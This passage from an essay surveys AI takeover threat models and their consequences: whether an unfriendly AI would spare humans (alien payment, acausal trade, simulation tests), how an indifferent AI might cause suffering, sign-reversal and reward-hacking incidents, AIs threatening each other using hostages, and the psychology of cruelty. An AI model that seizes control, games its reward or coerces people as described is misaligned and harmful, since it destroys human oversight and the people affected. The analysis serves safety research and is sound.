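Finally, the AI might never get round to keeping people alive. People and organisations are bad at pursuing very small aims unrelated to their main work, even when those aims would take almost no resources. Remembering the aim and planning for it can take more effort than the aim is worth. Greenblatt thinks an AI in charge of a vast industrial programme would probably handle this better than we do, so he rates the failure as plausible but unlikely.

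Christiano guesses that there is an 85% chance of AIs having some small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that it wouldn't be enough. A reader who accepted most of his framework put the chance of even a little caring at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader made a good argument that developers would have to get a great deal right to make an AI care about people in a way that would still suit them once it became superintelligent, and that developers that competent would probably have prevented the takeover. Christiano would presumably reply that humans evolved to be somewhat kind without anyone designing them to be. Who is right depends on whether useful caring often arises by accident or requires difficult engineering.

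### Payment from aliens

The 85% includes cases in which the AI doesn't care about people itself but expects somebody else to compensate it for keeping them alive. People themselves would probably have too little to offer, like horses after the invention of the car. Comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, doesn't show that an AI would keep people alive to trade with them. Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns. Trade reduces the labour needed from 26 hours to 25 in the efficient country and from 50 to 45 in the inefficient one. The calculation assumes that both sets of workers go on existing, so it doesn't show that they are worth more to a trading partner than the land and sunlight they live on.

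An AI that expected to meet a wealthy alien civilisation one day could scan people's brains before killing them, store the data for a billion years and sell it to the aliens. Soares thinks this is plausible. Storage would take so few resources that even a small chance of a sale might justify it. The AI might also keep people alive if it thought the aliens would pay enough extra for them.

But the buyers would have to want humans in particular. Greenblatt's reader observed that general benevolence wouldn't be enough, because a benevolent alien might prefer to spend the same resources on a trillion happy beings of some other kind. The reader still gave trade with aliens a joint probability of 5% to 10%, which made up most of the total chance they gave to any caring. Some buyers might give us a pleasant home, but others might want us for their own purposes.

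### Payment across worlds

A stranger proposal is that the AI might trade with people it will never meet. In acausal trade, two parties who cannot communicate each predict what the other would do, and they act on those predictions as if they had made a deal. Suppose that in some worlds humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and keeps control of its future. People there might make some paperclips for paperclip maximisers in other worlds, on condition that those machines spare the humans in the worlds they control. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible across all worlds might accept.

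A more concrete version uses simulations. Matolcsi traces it to a message that Rolf Nelson posted to an internet mailing list in 2007, and sets out his own version in steps:

1. A civilisation that has solved alignment and settled much of the universe simulates many planets on the brink of building advanced AI.
2. When an unfriendly AI takes over one of these planets, the civilisation watches what it does.
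3. The AI passes if it prevents the creation of dangerous rivals, leaves people free and changes its own code so that it will never harm them. It must do this before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
4. An AI that passes receives ten planets in the real universe, and one that fails gets at most a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over the real Earth cannot tell whether it is being tested in a simulation. Sparing people means giving up one planet if the world is real, but gaining ten if it is simulated.

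Let p be the probability that somebody is testing the AI and will pay, r the size of the reward, and c the cost of sparing people. Sparing them is worthwhile for the AI if

p·r > c.

(Strictly, the AI loses c only if the world is real, so c should be multiplied by 1 − p, but this makes little difference when p is small.) With a reward of ten planets and a loss of one, p has to exceed about a tenth. But the AI also loses resources through delay, and a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, which is far more than ten planets.

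Matolcsi recognises this problem and says those making the offer should raise it until it covers the AI's loss. If they offered a millionth of a universe, p would need to be only about one in 66,000 to cover a month's loss. In the comments on his post, Greenblatt suggested a more cautious example, in which the AI gives up less than one part in 100 million by sparing people and the expected reward, p·r, is one part in a million. The AI would still gain at least a hundred times what it gave up.

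### What Soares disputes

Soares had rejected simpler versions of this idea in a 2022 essay. He argued, for example, that humans can't expect half of an AI's universe if they are willing to offer less than half of their own in return. Matolcsi avoids this problem by asking for one planet and offering more than that in return. Soares's most serious objection in the comments was that there might be too few parties to provide what Matolcsi offers.

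On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches, and humanity might succeed at alignment in some and fail in others. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success needn't think it succeeds in 20% of the branches. The facts of computer science might make alignment too hard for a civilisation like ours in almost all of them, or easy enough in almost all of them, and we don't yet know which. If we fail, nearly all our close counterparts in other branches probably fail too.

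The numbers matter a lot. Suppose that successful branches compensate every unfriendly AI in unsuccessful branches for a month's delay, and that the trade wastes nothing.

| Share of branches in which humanity succeeds | Share of their resources that the successful branches must spend |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 part in 7 billion |
| 1 in a million | About 1 part in 66,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1.5% |
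| 1 in 66 billion | Everything |

Soares mentioned a far smaller share, one in 2^75, or about one in 4 × 10^22. With that share, the successful branches could trade away their whole universe and secure barely one star for the other branches.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt answered that such numbers are hard to reconcile with Soares's career. Someone who works on AI safety presumably thinks his work lowers the risk by at least one part in 10 billion. But his birth and every illness that made him miss a week's work depended on tiny chance events. If accidents like these can change the outcome even that much, success can't be as rare as one branch in 2^75. Soares replied that he had meant 2^75 as the point beyond which trade couldn't secure a star, not as an estimate. He thinks 75 lucky coin flips would very likely have been enough to save us if they had begun 50 years ago. His best guess is that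 they wouldn't be enough now if Earth is already doomed.

If we include branches that split from ours earlier, we find more that succeeded, but they contain different people. Those people would have less reason to care about us in particular, and they would have many other lost civilisations to rescue. Matolcsi replies that the rescuers only have to be enough like us to have thought of the same insurance scheme before they knew whether they would succeed, even if they aren't closely related to us.

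Even those with ample resources might choose to spend them on something else. Soares suspects that they would get more value from one big universe than from two small ones. Matolcsi thinks at least some people would give up resources to save Earth, and says he intends to. Another commenter questioned whether such a promise could bind anyone's future self, and compared it to a child's promise to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult might well honour the promise if it cost only one part in 100 million of the fortune.

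Humans who reward AIs for sparing people might also face competition. A victorious AI could run simulations that reward AIs for ignoring humans, and other civilisations could reward something else entirely. Matolcsi expects few of them to offer more than we would, because hardly anyone else has a special reason to want Earth preserved. He is less confident that an AI would take any of these rewards seriously. It might dismiss rewards from simulators it has never seen, which he calls one of the most serious objections to his case.

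### Where they still disagree

Soares had argued that a rescuing civilisation could not tell the worlds that really existed from the far larger number that merely might have, and so would waste nearly all the resources it offered. He withdrew this argument after Matolcsi persuaded him, in a private discussion about the terms of a bet, that it was wrong. The civilisation could, for instance, look for actual alien species in its own territory and wait until one was about to build an unfriendly AI. Soares now accepts that an unfriendly AI should be willing to take such an offer if the test is convincing.

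He still sees no need for the simulation. Anyone who would give an AI two stars for sparing its makers could introduce themselves and buy the makers from it openly. He thinks the scheme amounts to selling humans to aliens, and he expects the results to be strange more often than pleasant. His top suggestion for what to expect after an unfriendly AI takes over is still "oblivion". Matolcsi would keep the simulations because they might also influence an AI that has found no friendly aliens within reach, but he adds that this disagreement may not be very important.

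Soares and Matolcsi also differ over what counts as being saved. Anyone who wanted humans to live on could re-create them in their own universe, which might be simpler than bribing a distant AI. Soares thinks they might well prefer this. The people on Earth would then die in the ordinary sense, even if copies of them lived on elsewhere. Matolcsi wants living people left on Earth, and says he would offer much less for uploads.

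Greenblatt agrees with most of Matolcsi's argument but points out a problem with timing. The AI would have to give up the most to spare people during a takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be able to predict what distant civilisations would do. If the promised reward doesn't affect the AI's early choices, those civilisations have no reason to offer it. By the time the AI is capable enough to work this out, it may already have killed most of the people they hoped to save.

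## How people could suffer under an AI that does not hate them

Soares, Christiano and Matolcsi debate whether an AI would leave people alive, but people could survive a takeover and still be miserable. An indifferent AI would keep people or other minds suffering only if they helped it get something it wanted.

An AI that does not hate people could make them suffer in four ways. It might use minds as test subjects or workers. It might have a goal about people that is slightly wrong, or a good goal with the sign reversed, so that it pursues what it was meant to prevent. Or it might harm people to put pressure on another AI that values them.

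### Experiments, simulations and workers

An AI would probably find living people most useful as test subjects soon after a takeover, when it still had things to learn from them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik imagines a "rogue AI" that takes samples, keeps specimens and runs laboratory experiments before it destroys life on Earth. Unlike AM, it would have no reason to continue an experiment once it had the answer, or to make one more painful than necessary, but it also wouldn't use an anaesthetic if that took any effort.

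Once the AI had scanned people's brains, it could experiment on large numbers of copies and restart them at will. Sotala and Gloor describe a possibility Bostrom raised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI could simulate people in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them in various situations to study psychology and society, and then destroy them. Bostrom called this mind crime. The victims could be copies of real people or people the AI had made up. Each simulation might be short, but the AI could keep running new ones as long as it had something to learn.

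An AI that expected to meet aliens might also simulate whole worlds to learn what they were likely to be like. DiGiovanni points out that a faithful simulation of how the aliens evolved could contain many generations of suffering animals. Tomasik suspects that brains and ecosystems are too complicated for simple models, so the AI would have to simulate large numbers of them in fine detail. He adds that simulating a planet with complete precision would probably take a computer larger than the planet, so the AI would have to approximate most of the physics and save the detail for important things, such as the cells of living creatures. That detail is also the most likely to affect whether the creatures feel anything.

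The AI's workers might suffer too. Sotala and Gloor argue that pain guides behaviour in so many animals that it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI that builds robots or software workers might therefore end up using pain as well. These workers might feel little happiness to make up for it. On one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build up an individual's own skills and friendships. An AI that wanted to stay in control might find fear useful in its workers but not want them to gather resources of their own.

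It is a long step from a theory of human emotion to machines that nobody has designed. Tomasik gives reasons to expect less suffering. Setting up a paperclip factory on a new planet would take flexible intelligence, but running it might not, and simple machines repeating a fixed process would have few accidents and no hunger or conflict. An AI with w = 0 would choose whichever design worked even slightly better, regardless of whether it caused pain. Nobody knows whether painful or painless designs work better.

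Living people would make poor workers for a mature superintelligence because machines could do the work better. Uploaded copies of people might be useful for longer. Bostrom worried that anxious or unhappy uploads could turn out to be the most productive, but purpose-built software would presumably replace them eventually. Most of the suffering would then fall on these new minds, and it could last as long as the AI's industry needed them.

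An AI that cared a little might still cause suffering. If it cared only about humans, it could look after everyone on Earth and still run its factories with other minds that suffer. Sotala and Gloor think even an AI that wanted to maximise happiness and minimise suffering might accept suffering workers if better ones took longer to develop. They cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives.

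Tomasik compared the suffering a typical rogue AI might cause with the suffering in a future shaped by a "human-inspired AI", which keeps human values. He used numbers in arbitrary units, which he describes as made up.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker processes | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that people would think crazy | −10 | – |
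| Simulations that people want for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | −15 |
| Unknown physics that allows a much larger universe | −100 | −70 |
| Undiscovered ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

Tomasik says the analysis has huge error bars, so the difference between the totals means nothing. One changed assumption can outweigh it. If the rogue AI wanted to minimise something, such as cancer, he would replace its −100 with about +50, raising its total to −60. The reasons behind the entries are more informative. Human values score better on experiments because people have some empathy, but worse on simulations because people want to create minds, for example as characters in violent games, while a paperclip maximiser doesn't.

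Nearly all these entries concern minds that don't exist yet. The comparison somewhat supports the idea that suffering could continue after human extinction, but it is little help in predicting what would happen to people alive during a takeover.

### Goals that are nearly right

Suppose developers give a superintelligence the goal of maximising the total happiness people report, with each person giving a score from 0 to 10. Eight billion people can score at most 80 billion points. Each death removes up to ten points, so the AI has a reason to keep people alive, cure their diseases and increase the population. So far, this goal is much better for people than maximising paperclips.

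But the AI gains the points whether or not the answers are true. It could get a 10 from someone by giving them a good life, but threats, drugs or changes to the brain might be quicker, and a method that worked on everyone would avoid having to satisfy billions of different wishes. In the formula, H could fall far below zero while G reached its maximum. The AI would have no reason to stop, so the victims would include living people and then their descendants.

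The AI might end this suffering in its search for efficiency. If its goal defined "people" loosely, it could build vast numbers of simple devices that reported a 10, and use everyone's land for them. People would die, as they would under a paperclip maximiser, and the devices might feel nothing. The misery would last only if the goal required real human minds but misdefined what makes their lives good.

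An AI could also create new minds that suffer. In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines an AI that tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but has a slightly mistaken idea of a happy mind. The creatures it makes have slightly abnormal brains and suffer from severe mental illness. This could happen if the AI left out details of the human brain to save computing power. Tomasik thinks a paperclip maximiser has almost no chance of making the same mistake, because paperclips are nothing like people.

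In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, Yudkowsky uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that most simple goals lead only to death, because the best arrangement of matter for achieving them contains no people. To produce something worse, an AI's goal has to specify particular states that people would dread. Few goals do this, but an AI designed around human values is much closer to having such a goal than a paperclip maximiser is.

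People sometimes cause harm when they try to help. Tomasik cites the Buddhist tradition of freeing doomed animals, which has become a business in some places. Hunters trap birds, sell them to worshippers who release them, and then wait to catch the same birds again. This trade exists only because people care about the birds.

An AI could also learn human values accurately and still cause suffering, because some of those values lead to suffering. Sotala and Gloor mention people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to a value like that might enforce it forever. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* similarly argues that a technically aligned AI could preserve and amplify present-day values, including their flaws.

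Tomasik concludes that the risk of a near miss is lowest when developers either make no attempt to give an AI human values or succeed completely, and highest somewhere in between. But an AI that had learned most human values might avoid simulating the worst kinds of agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate them whenever it was useful. People who still controlled a faulty AI could also notice the mistake and correct it. Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether near misses cause more suffering in total than other failures.

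Developers already train AI systems on slightly wrong goals, though the consequences have been much milder. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a model at OpenAI to write summaries that people would rate highly. They told the raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but said nothing about copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences, and 98% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were copied. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by humans 84% of the time. The researchers disagreed with the raters, and concluded that those in a hurry had probably been checking for copying because that was easy.

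Later systems have similar faults. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied models that developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. The models tended to favour superficial features, such as length, that people slightly disliked. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. This is good evidence that AI systems learn imperfect versions of what people want, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence with an imperfect goal would make people miserable, since most such goals might still lead it to kill them.

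### A reversed sign

The 2019 project at OpenAI also produced the best-known example of an AI trained towards the opposite of what its developers intended. Ziegler and colleagues were training a language model to continue passages of text in a positive tone. The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (OpenAI, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, 2019), which is tiny by today's standards.

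The training had two parts. A reward model, which had learned from human ratings, predicted how much people would like each piece of text. A penalty then discouraged the language model from drifting too far from ordinary language. In outline, the training was supposed to maximise

r − β·D,

where r is the predicted rating, D measures the drift, and β sets the size of the penalty. A change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of this whole expression, which would have made it −r + β·D. That would normally have produced gibberish, because the penalty would have turned into a reward for drifting. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, and the two reversals cancelled out for that part. The model was therefore maximising

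−r − β·D.

The model kept writing fluent English while training pushed it toward the text that people would rate lowest. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to halt a training run, as workers in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

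The bug shows that one mistake can turn a system that has learned what people dislike into one that produces it, while leaving the system competent. After the reversal, the system was rewarded for writing the explicit text that low ratings were meant to keep out. The same mistake would be far more dangerous in a superintelligence with a complete and accurate description of human values. If its developers accidentally reversed the sign, w would be negative, and the superintelligence would have the same reason as AM to keep people alive and miserable, even if it had no feelings about them and nobody had meant any harm. The suffering could include new minds as well as living people, and it would have no natural end.

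GPT-2 had no means of acting on the world, though, and no plan to stop anyone from switching it off. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the incident, one commenter put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million for an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal. The commenter argued that the AI would usually fail to learn anything, and that its developers would notice the mistake long before it was clever enough to deceive them. Another replied that a serious company had already made this mistake with an important system, and a third considered even a one in 30,000 chance far too high for such a bad outcome.

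The first commenter's argument is weaker for an AI that already knows a lot before developers give it the faulty goal. The 2019 model had learned English before the bug appeared, and developers still usually train a language model on large amounts of text before they adjust its behaviour, though the commenter thought such a design unlikely. The other half of the argument is stronger, because a complete reversal is easy to spot if somebody checks before the system can act on its own. A subtler error, or one that affected only rare situations, would be harder to find.

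A recent experiment shows how a partial reversal can spread. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from either medicine or finance, labelling the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. One of the models had never preferred a harmful answer before. After training on medicine, it did so in 86% of test pairs from seven other fields, such as law and home safety, and after training on finance, in 97%. Its score on a standard test of reward models fell by only about five points out of 100, so a developer who relied on that test could easily have missed the problem.

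But the reversal was far from complete. On eight broader questions, including one about ruling the world, the model preferred the harmful answer in only 17% of pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training. That is a serious fault in a model that developers use to train other AI systems, but it is not a precise reversal of human values.

Tomasik explains why some people worry about even a tiny chance that an AI meant to minimise suffering will maximise it instead. Suppose the future will, by default, contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that minimises suffering can then prevent at most that millionth. If the chance of accidentally reversing its goal is greater than one in a million, giving the AI that goal increases expected suffering. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic, and it depends on a default level of suffering that nobody can measure.

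Ordinary precautions, such as having independent teams specify the goal, would catch many sign errors. Yudkowsky also considers adding a decoy to the AI's goal, but thinks it would fail. The goal would rank something harmless, such as a sheet of paper with a certain code written on it, as the worst possible event. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with those sheets, which would kill everyone but be no worse than filling it with paperclips. Yudkowsky's objection is that an AI that was working properly would realise that nobody would write the code if its goal didn't mention it, so it would have a reason to leave the decoy out of its successor's goals.

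He would rather not give an early AI a full description of human values. It could perform limited tasks, cause only the effects its operators had approved, and treat "dead or worse" as a single category to avoid. If its goal were then reversed, it wouldn't aim for anything worse than death. One reader objected that such an AI wouldn't prefer death to something worse if it had to choose. Another doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they hate. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about both, so this precaution would have to keep that knowledge out of their goals, which is harder to check than keeping it out of their training data.

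### Threats between AIs

An AI with no interest in people might still harm them if another AI cared about them. For example, it could demand the other AI's territory and threaten to make people suffer if the other AI refused. Yudkowsky points out that an AI with a full description of human values is especially vulnerable to such threats, because threatening it with whatever it considers worst is most effective.

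The victims would be whoever the rival cared about. If the rival cared about living people, the other AI might keep them alive as hostages. If it cared about all minds that can suffer, the other AI could threaten to create new ones and make them suffer, perhaps in far greater numbers than there are people. Sotala and Gloor therefore warn against having an AI fall back on the goal of reducing suffering if its main goal fails a safety check, because other superintelligences could then control it by creating suffering.

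If the other side gives in, a threat succeeds without harming anyone. If it doesn't, carrying out the threat uses resources and no longer wins the territory, so an AI that considered only future consequences would usually give up. It might still carry out the threat so that other rivals would believe its next one. It might also have committed itself in advance, perhaps by changing its own code, because rivals would not fear a threat it could abandon.

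Let d be what the AI gains if the rival gives in, k what it loses by carrying out the threat, and p the probability that the rival gives in. If the AI always keeps its word, making the threat is worthwhile when

p·d > (1 − p)·k.

If the territory is worth nine units and carrying out the threat uses one, p, the chance that the threat works, only has to exceed a tenth. The AI could gain on average even if almost nine in ten of its threats failed, and people would suffer each time one failed. How long they suffered would depend on what the AI had threatened. The suffering might end early if the two sides reached an agreement or the rival rescued the victims.

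Clifton argues in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that intelligence may not be enough to prevent costly conflict, defined as a result that is worse for everyone involved than some other possible outcome, such as a deal. DiGiovanni expects the causes of war between rational humans to apply to AIs too. For example, each side may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't and have a reason to exaggerate, or a side that is growing stronger may be unable to guarantee that it will honour an agreement later. A spiteful AI, which wants to frustrate its rival as an end in itself, might not regard the conflict as a loss.

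The rival could instead adopt a policy of never giving in. If everyone believed the policy, p would be zero and nobody would gain by threatening the rival. This is probably the best reply to the argument from threats, and superintelligences that could read each other's code might easily prove that they had such a policy. But they could prove a commitment to carry out threats just as easily. If one AI commits to punishing refusal before it learns that the other has committed to refusing, both will keep their commitments and people will suffer. The policy would also fail against an AI that wrongly believed its rival was bluffing.

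People could not suffer in this way if a single AI won outright, because it would have no rivals to threaten. While several AIs remain, redirecting their threats might also protect people. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an agent with an extra goal of preventing something harmless, which it cares about exactly as much as preventing the real harm. Anyone who wants to threaten the agent can then threaten the harmless thing and expect the same response. If the agent refuses and the other side carries out the threat, nobody gets hurt. The threatening side loses nothing, so it has less reason to resist this arrangement than a policy of never giving in, but it has to believe that the agent really cares about the harmless thing.

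The surrogate goal resembles Yudkowsky's decoy, but its equal weighting may keep an AI from discarding it for the same reason. An AI that regarded the decoy as worse than anything else would gain by removing it, because it would prefer its enemies to threaten people instead. That gain disappears if the AI regards the two threats as equally bad.

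## What cruelty requires that indifference lacks

An AI that experiments on people, or threatens them to put pressure on a rival, has a goal other than their misery and would stop once it achieved that goal. AM, the computer in Ellison's story, wants the misery itself. A machine with a psychopath's mind need not resemble AM, because lacking concern for other people's suffering is different from enjoying it, and psychologists measure the two traits separately.

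### Callousness

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits. The main American psychiatric manual doesn't list it as a separate diagnosis, and the closest one it has is antisocial personality disorder. Researchers usually measure psychopathy with a checklist that the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed in his work with prisoners. An assessor interviews the person, reads their records and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2. By convention, a total of 30 or more counts as psychopathy. The items include superficial charm, habitual lying, lack of remorse, callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of realistic long-term goals, but none is about enjoying other people's pain.

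A superintelligence would hardly be impulsive or bad at planning, so the comparison with psychopaths depends on callousness. Callous people usually harm others for some other purpose. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) summarises earlier research as showing that psychopaths have no qualms about hurting people but that their goals are largely instrumental. A robber without a conscience may shoot a witness, but he has no interest in the witness afterwards, so his w in the formula is zero, like the paperclip maximiser's.

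Human psychopaths do so much damage because they live among people and want things from them, such as money, sex and admiration. Those wants are part of G, so a callous superintelligence that wanted only paperclips would treat people the same way the indifferent optimiser would. If it also had a psychopath's appetite for admiration or control, it would have a use for living people.

### Two kinds of cruelty

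In *Cruelty, Kindness, and Unnecessary Suffering* (1980), the philosopher Tom Regan distinguished a "brutal" sense of cruelty, which he explains in his book *The Case for Animal Rights*. Sadistic cruelty means enjoying the suffering one causes, while brutal cruelty means causing suffering without feeling the pity or mercy that others think appropriate. Regan compares brutal people to lions, which seem unaware of the pain they cause their prey.

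Whether an indifferent AI counts as brutal depends on whether we should expect pity from a machine, as we do from people but not from lions. *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for Its Own Sake* (2022) defines cruelty more narrowly, as a disposition to take delight in making others suffer. By that definition, an indifferent AI wouldn't be cruel. The paper adds that cruel people need not properly understand their victims' moral standing.

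The motive matters to the victims, whatever word we use for it. A brutal person loses interest in people who are neither useful nor in the way, but a sadist needs victims who are alive and can feel.

Cruelty requires a motive to make others suffer as well as the ability to recognise their suffering. Mayes, in *Naturalizing Cruelty*, notes that people widely regard cruelty as uniquely human. They define it as deliberately making others suffer and assume that only humans can recognise suffering in others. A superintelligence could presumably recognise suffering at least as well as we do, so if it weren't cruel, it would be because it lacked the motive.

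### Experiments on everyday sadism

Buckels and colleagues tested whether people who enjoy hurting others would choose to do so when they had alternatives. They studied what they call everyday sadism, a milder trait than the sadism of criminals, in two groups of 71 psychology students.

Students in the first group chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing pill bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring ice water. The bugs had names (Muffin, Ike and Tootsie), and the killing machine was a coffee grinder with a hidden barrier that protected the bugs. About 27% chose to kill bugs and another 27% chose to help.

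A student whose sadism score was one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of making a crueller choice. The estimate is imprecise (the odds ratio for one point on the sadism scale was 3.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.09 to 10.76), and the effect was not statistically significant without controlling for gender and fear of bugs. Among students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs reported much more pleasure than those who didn't, but killing bugs made no difference to pleasure among students with low scores.

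The second group played a computer game against a fictitious opponent. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise of up to 90 decibels. The opponent never did, so the students had nothing to retaliate for. For 32 of them, giving a blast took no effort. Among these students, psychopathy and sadism both predicted stronger blasts, with standardised coefficients of 0.42 and 0.35. The other 39 had to count letters in a page of nonsense text before each blast. Among them, sadism predicted stronger blasts with a coefficient of 0.62, while psychopathy had no clear effect.

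In the formula, the boring task is a loss in G, and only someone with a negative w would accept it to hurt a stranger. The result fits that idea but is weak. The p-value for sadism was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the reported statistics imply that this analysis included only 27 students.

In the condition without the task, students who scored high on psychopathy blasted a harmless opponent, perhaps from competitiveness or because they found it amusing. An indifferent player would have had no reason to do so, even though it took no effort. Real psychopaths are therefore probably not as indifferent as a paperclip maximiser.

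### Revenge, dominance and punishment

Other human motives besides sadism also concern what happens to a victim. Someone who wants revenge wants a particular person to suffer for an injury, and often wants that person to know why. Someone who wants dominance needs other people to submit. Someone who punishes for moral reasons thinks the victim deserves to suffer. The victim's death would satisfy some of these motives but not others.

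| Motive | What it aims at | Would the victim's death satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Callousness (no motive of its own) | Whatever else the agent wants | Yes, if the victim was in the way |
| Sadism | The victim's suffering | No, because the suffering would end |
| Revenge | Suffering in return for an injury | Often |
| Dominance | The victim's submission | Usually not, because the dead can't submit |
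| Moral punishment | Suffering that the punisher thinks the victim deserves | It depends on the sentence |
| Spite | Frustrating what the victim wants | Often, because most people want to live |

A vengeful or spiteful superintelligence might therefore simply kill everyone, as an indifferent one would. One that wanted to dominate people would keep them alive but might not make them suffer if they obeyed.

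Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested how these motives depend on how people see their victims. They use "dehumanisation" to mean failing to recognise that someone has thoughts, sensations and emotions. They expected it to make people more willing to harm others for gain, because it weakens sympathy, but no more willing to punish them, because there is little point in punishing something that can't understand what is happening to it.

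The study consisted of five online experiments with American participants. In the first (187 people), participants who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of sweatshops and animal experiments (r = −0.39). There was no such relationship for executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers (r = −0.01). In the second (101 people), participants who saw less of a mind in Iraqi civilians were more likely to approve of drone strikes that killed them (r = −0.34). For strikes on terrorists, the correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.11).

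The third experiment (363 people) tested whether dehumanising someone makes people more willing to hurt him. Participants imagined breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he had recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read that he was called John and was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. Others read only that he was a man. Leaving out the description raised willingness to hurt him for money from 3.90 to 4.64 on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation. It barely changed willingness to punish him (4.13 with the description and 4.04 without). However, the difference between the two effects was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.086), and calling someone "a man" is a very mild form of dehumanisation.

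The last two experiments (352 and 362 people) tested the reverse, whether planning to hurt someone changes how much of a mind we see in them. Some participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or as a punishment. Those who imagined doing it for money rated the stranger's mind lower than people who imagined no harm, 3.91 compared with 4.46 out of 5. When the stranger was asleep, and so seemed to have less of a mind, imagining the punishment raised the rating from 2.98 to 3.60.

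The participants were paid 25 cents to imagine minor injuries, so the results may not apply to atrocities. Critics objected that the study left out broader forms of dehumanisation. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) answered that they had deliberately used a narrow definition, and that the critics had not disputed the findings.

The findings about money probably don't carry over to an indifferent AI. People may play down a victim's mind because noticing it would make them feel sympathy or guilt, but an AI with w = 0 has no sympathy to suppress. The findings about punishment are more relevant, because they suggest that a wish to punish requires a victim who can think and feel. A superintelligence would know that people can do both, but knowing this wouldn't make it want to punish them.

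### Do cruel people see their victims as human?

In *Humanism* (2016), the philosopher Kate Manne criticises the popular idea that people commit atrocities mainly because they fail to see their victims as fellow human beings. That idea does fit some cases. The philosopher Raimond Gaita describes a woman who had recently lost a child and saw a Vietnamese mother grieving for hers in a documentary about the Vietnam War. The woman said it was different for the Vietnamese because they could "simply have more". She could dismiss the other mother's grief because she didn't believe it was as deep as her own.

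Manne accepts that dehumanisation sometimes explains cruelty, but thinks philosophers overstate its power. One of her examples is Elliot Rodger, who committed a massacre in California in 2014 as revenge on women who he felt had rejected or ignored him. He could resent them for this only because he knew they could choose. Manne tentatively extends the argument to genocide, where the perpetrators' behaviour, including mass rape, often suggests that they see their victims as all too human.

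The psychologist Paul Bloom similarly argues that the people responsible for slavery, genocide and misogyny often see their victims as very human, which in some respects reverses the usual account, according to Cognition and Culture's *How human are the dehumanised?* He quotes Manne's point that a being with reason and judgement could also manipulate or shame you. The Blog of the APA's *Humanist Feminism and Dehumanization* (2025) makes a related argument that perpetrators of wartime sexual violence aim to ruin their victims' plans and hopes, so they must recognise that the victims have them.

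The philosopher David Livingstone Smith used to argue that people think of their victims as less than human in order to overcome their inhibitions against violence. He later accepted that perpetrators also recognise their victims' humanity, as the University of New England's *David Livingstone Smith publishes new views on dehumanization* reports. Smith (2025) argues in *Real Dehumanization* that perpetrators hold both beliefs at once. They can see that the victims are human, but they also believe people they trust as experts, who say otherwise. He compares this with believing a physicist who says that a solid-looking chair is mostly empty space. The contradiction makes the victims seem monstrous, much as a werewolf is more disturbing than a wolf.

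Manne and Smith disagree partly about how to interpret behaviour. If people's beliefs are consistent, someone who humiliates a victim must believe the victim is human. Smith thinks the mind is often inconsistent, so a person who humiliates a victim may still sincerely believe the victim is subhuman. He also rejects defining dehumanisation as denying that people have minds, because the Nazis thought Jews capable of conspiring to rule the world. If he is right, the experiments by Rai and colleagues are weak evidence against his theory, because they measured something other than dehumanisation as he defines it. The experiments suggest that Nazi comparisons of Jews to rats may have done less to fuel officials' hatred than to reduce the German public's sympathy.

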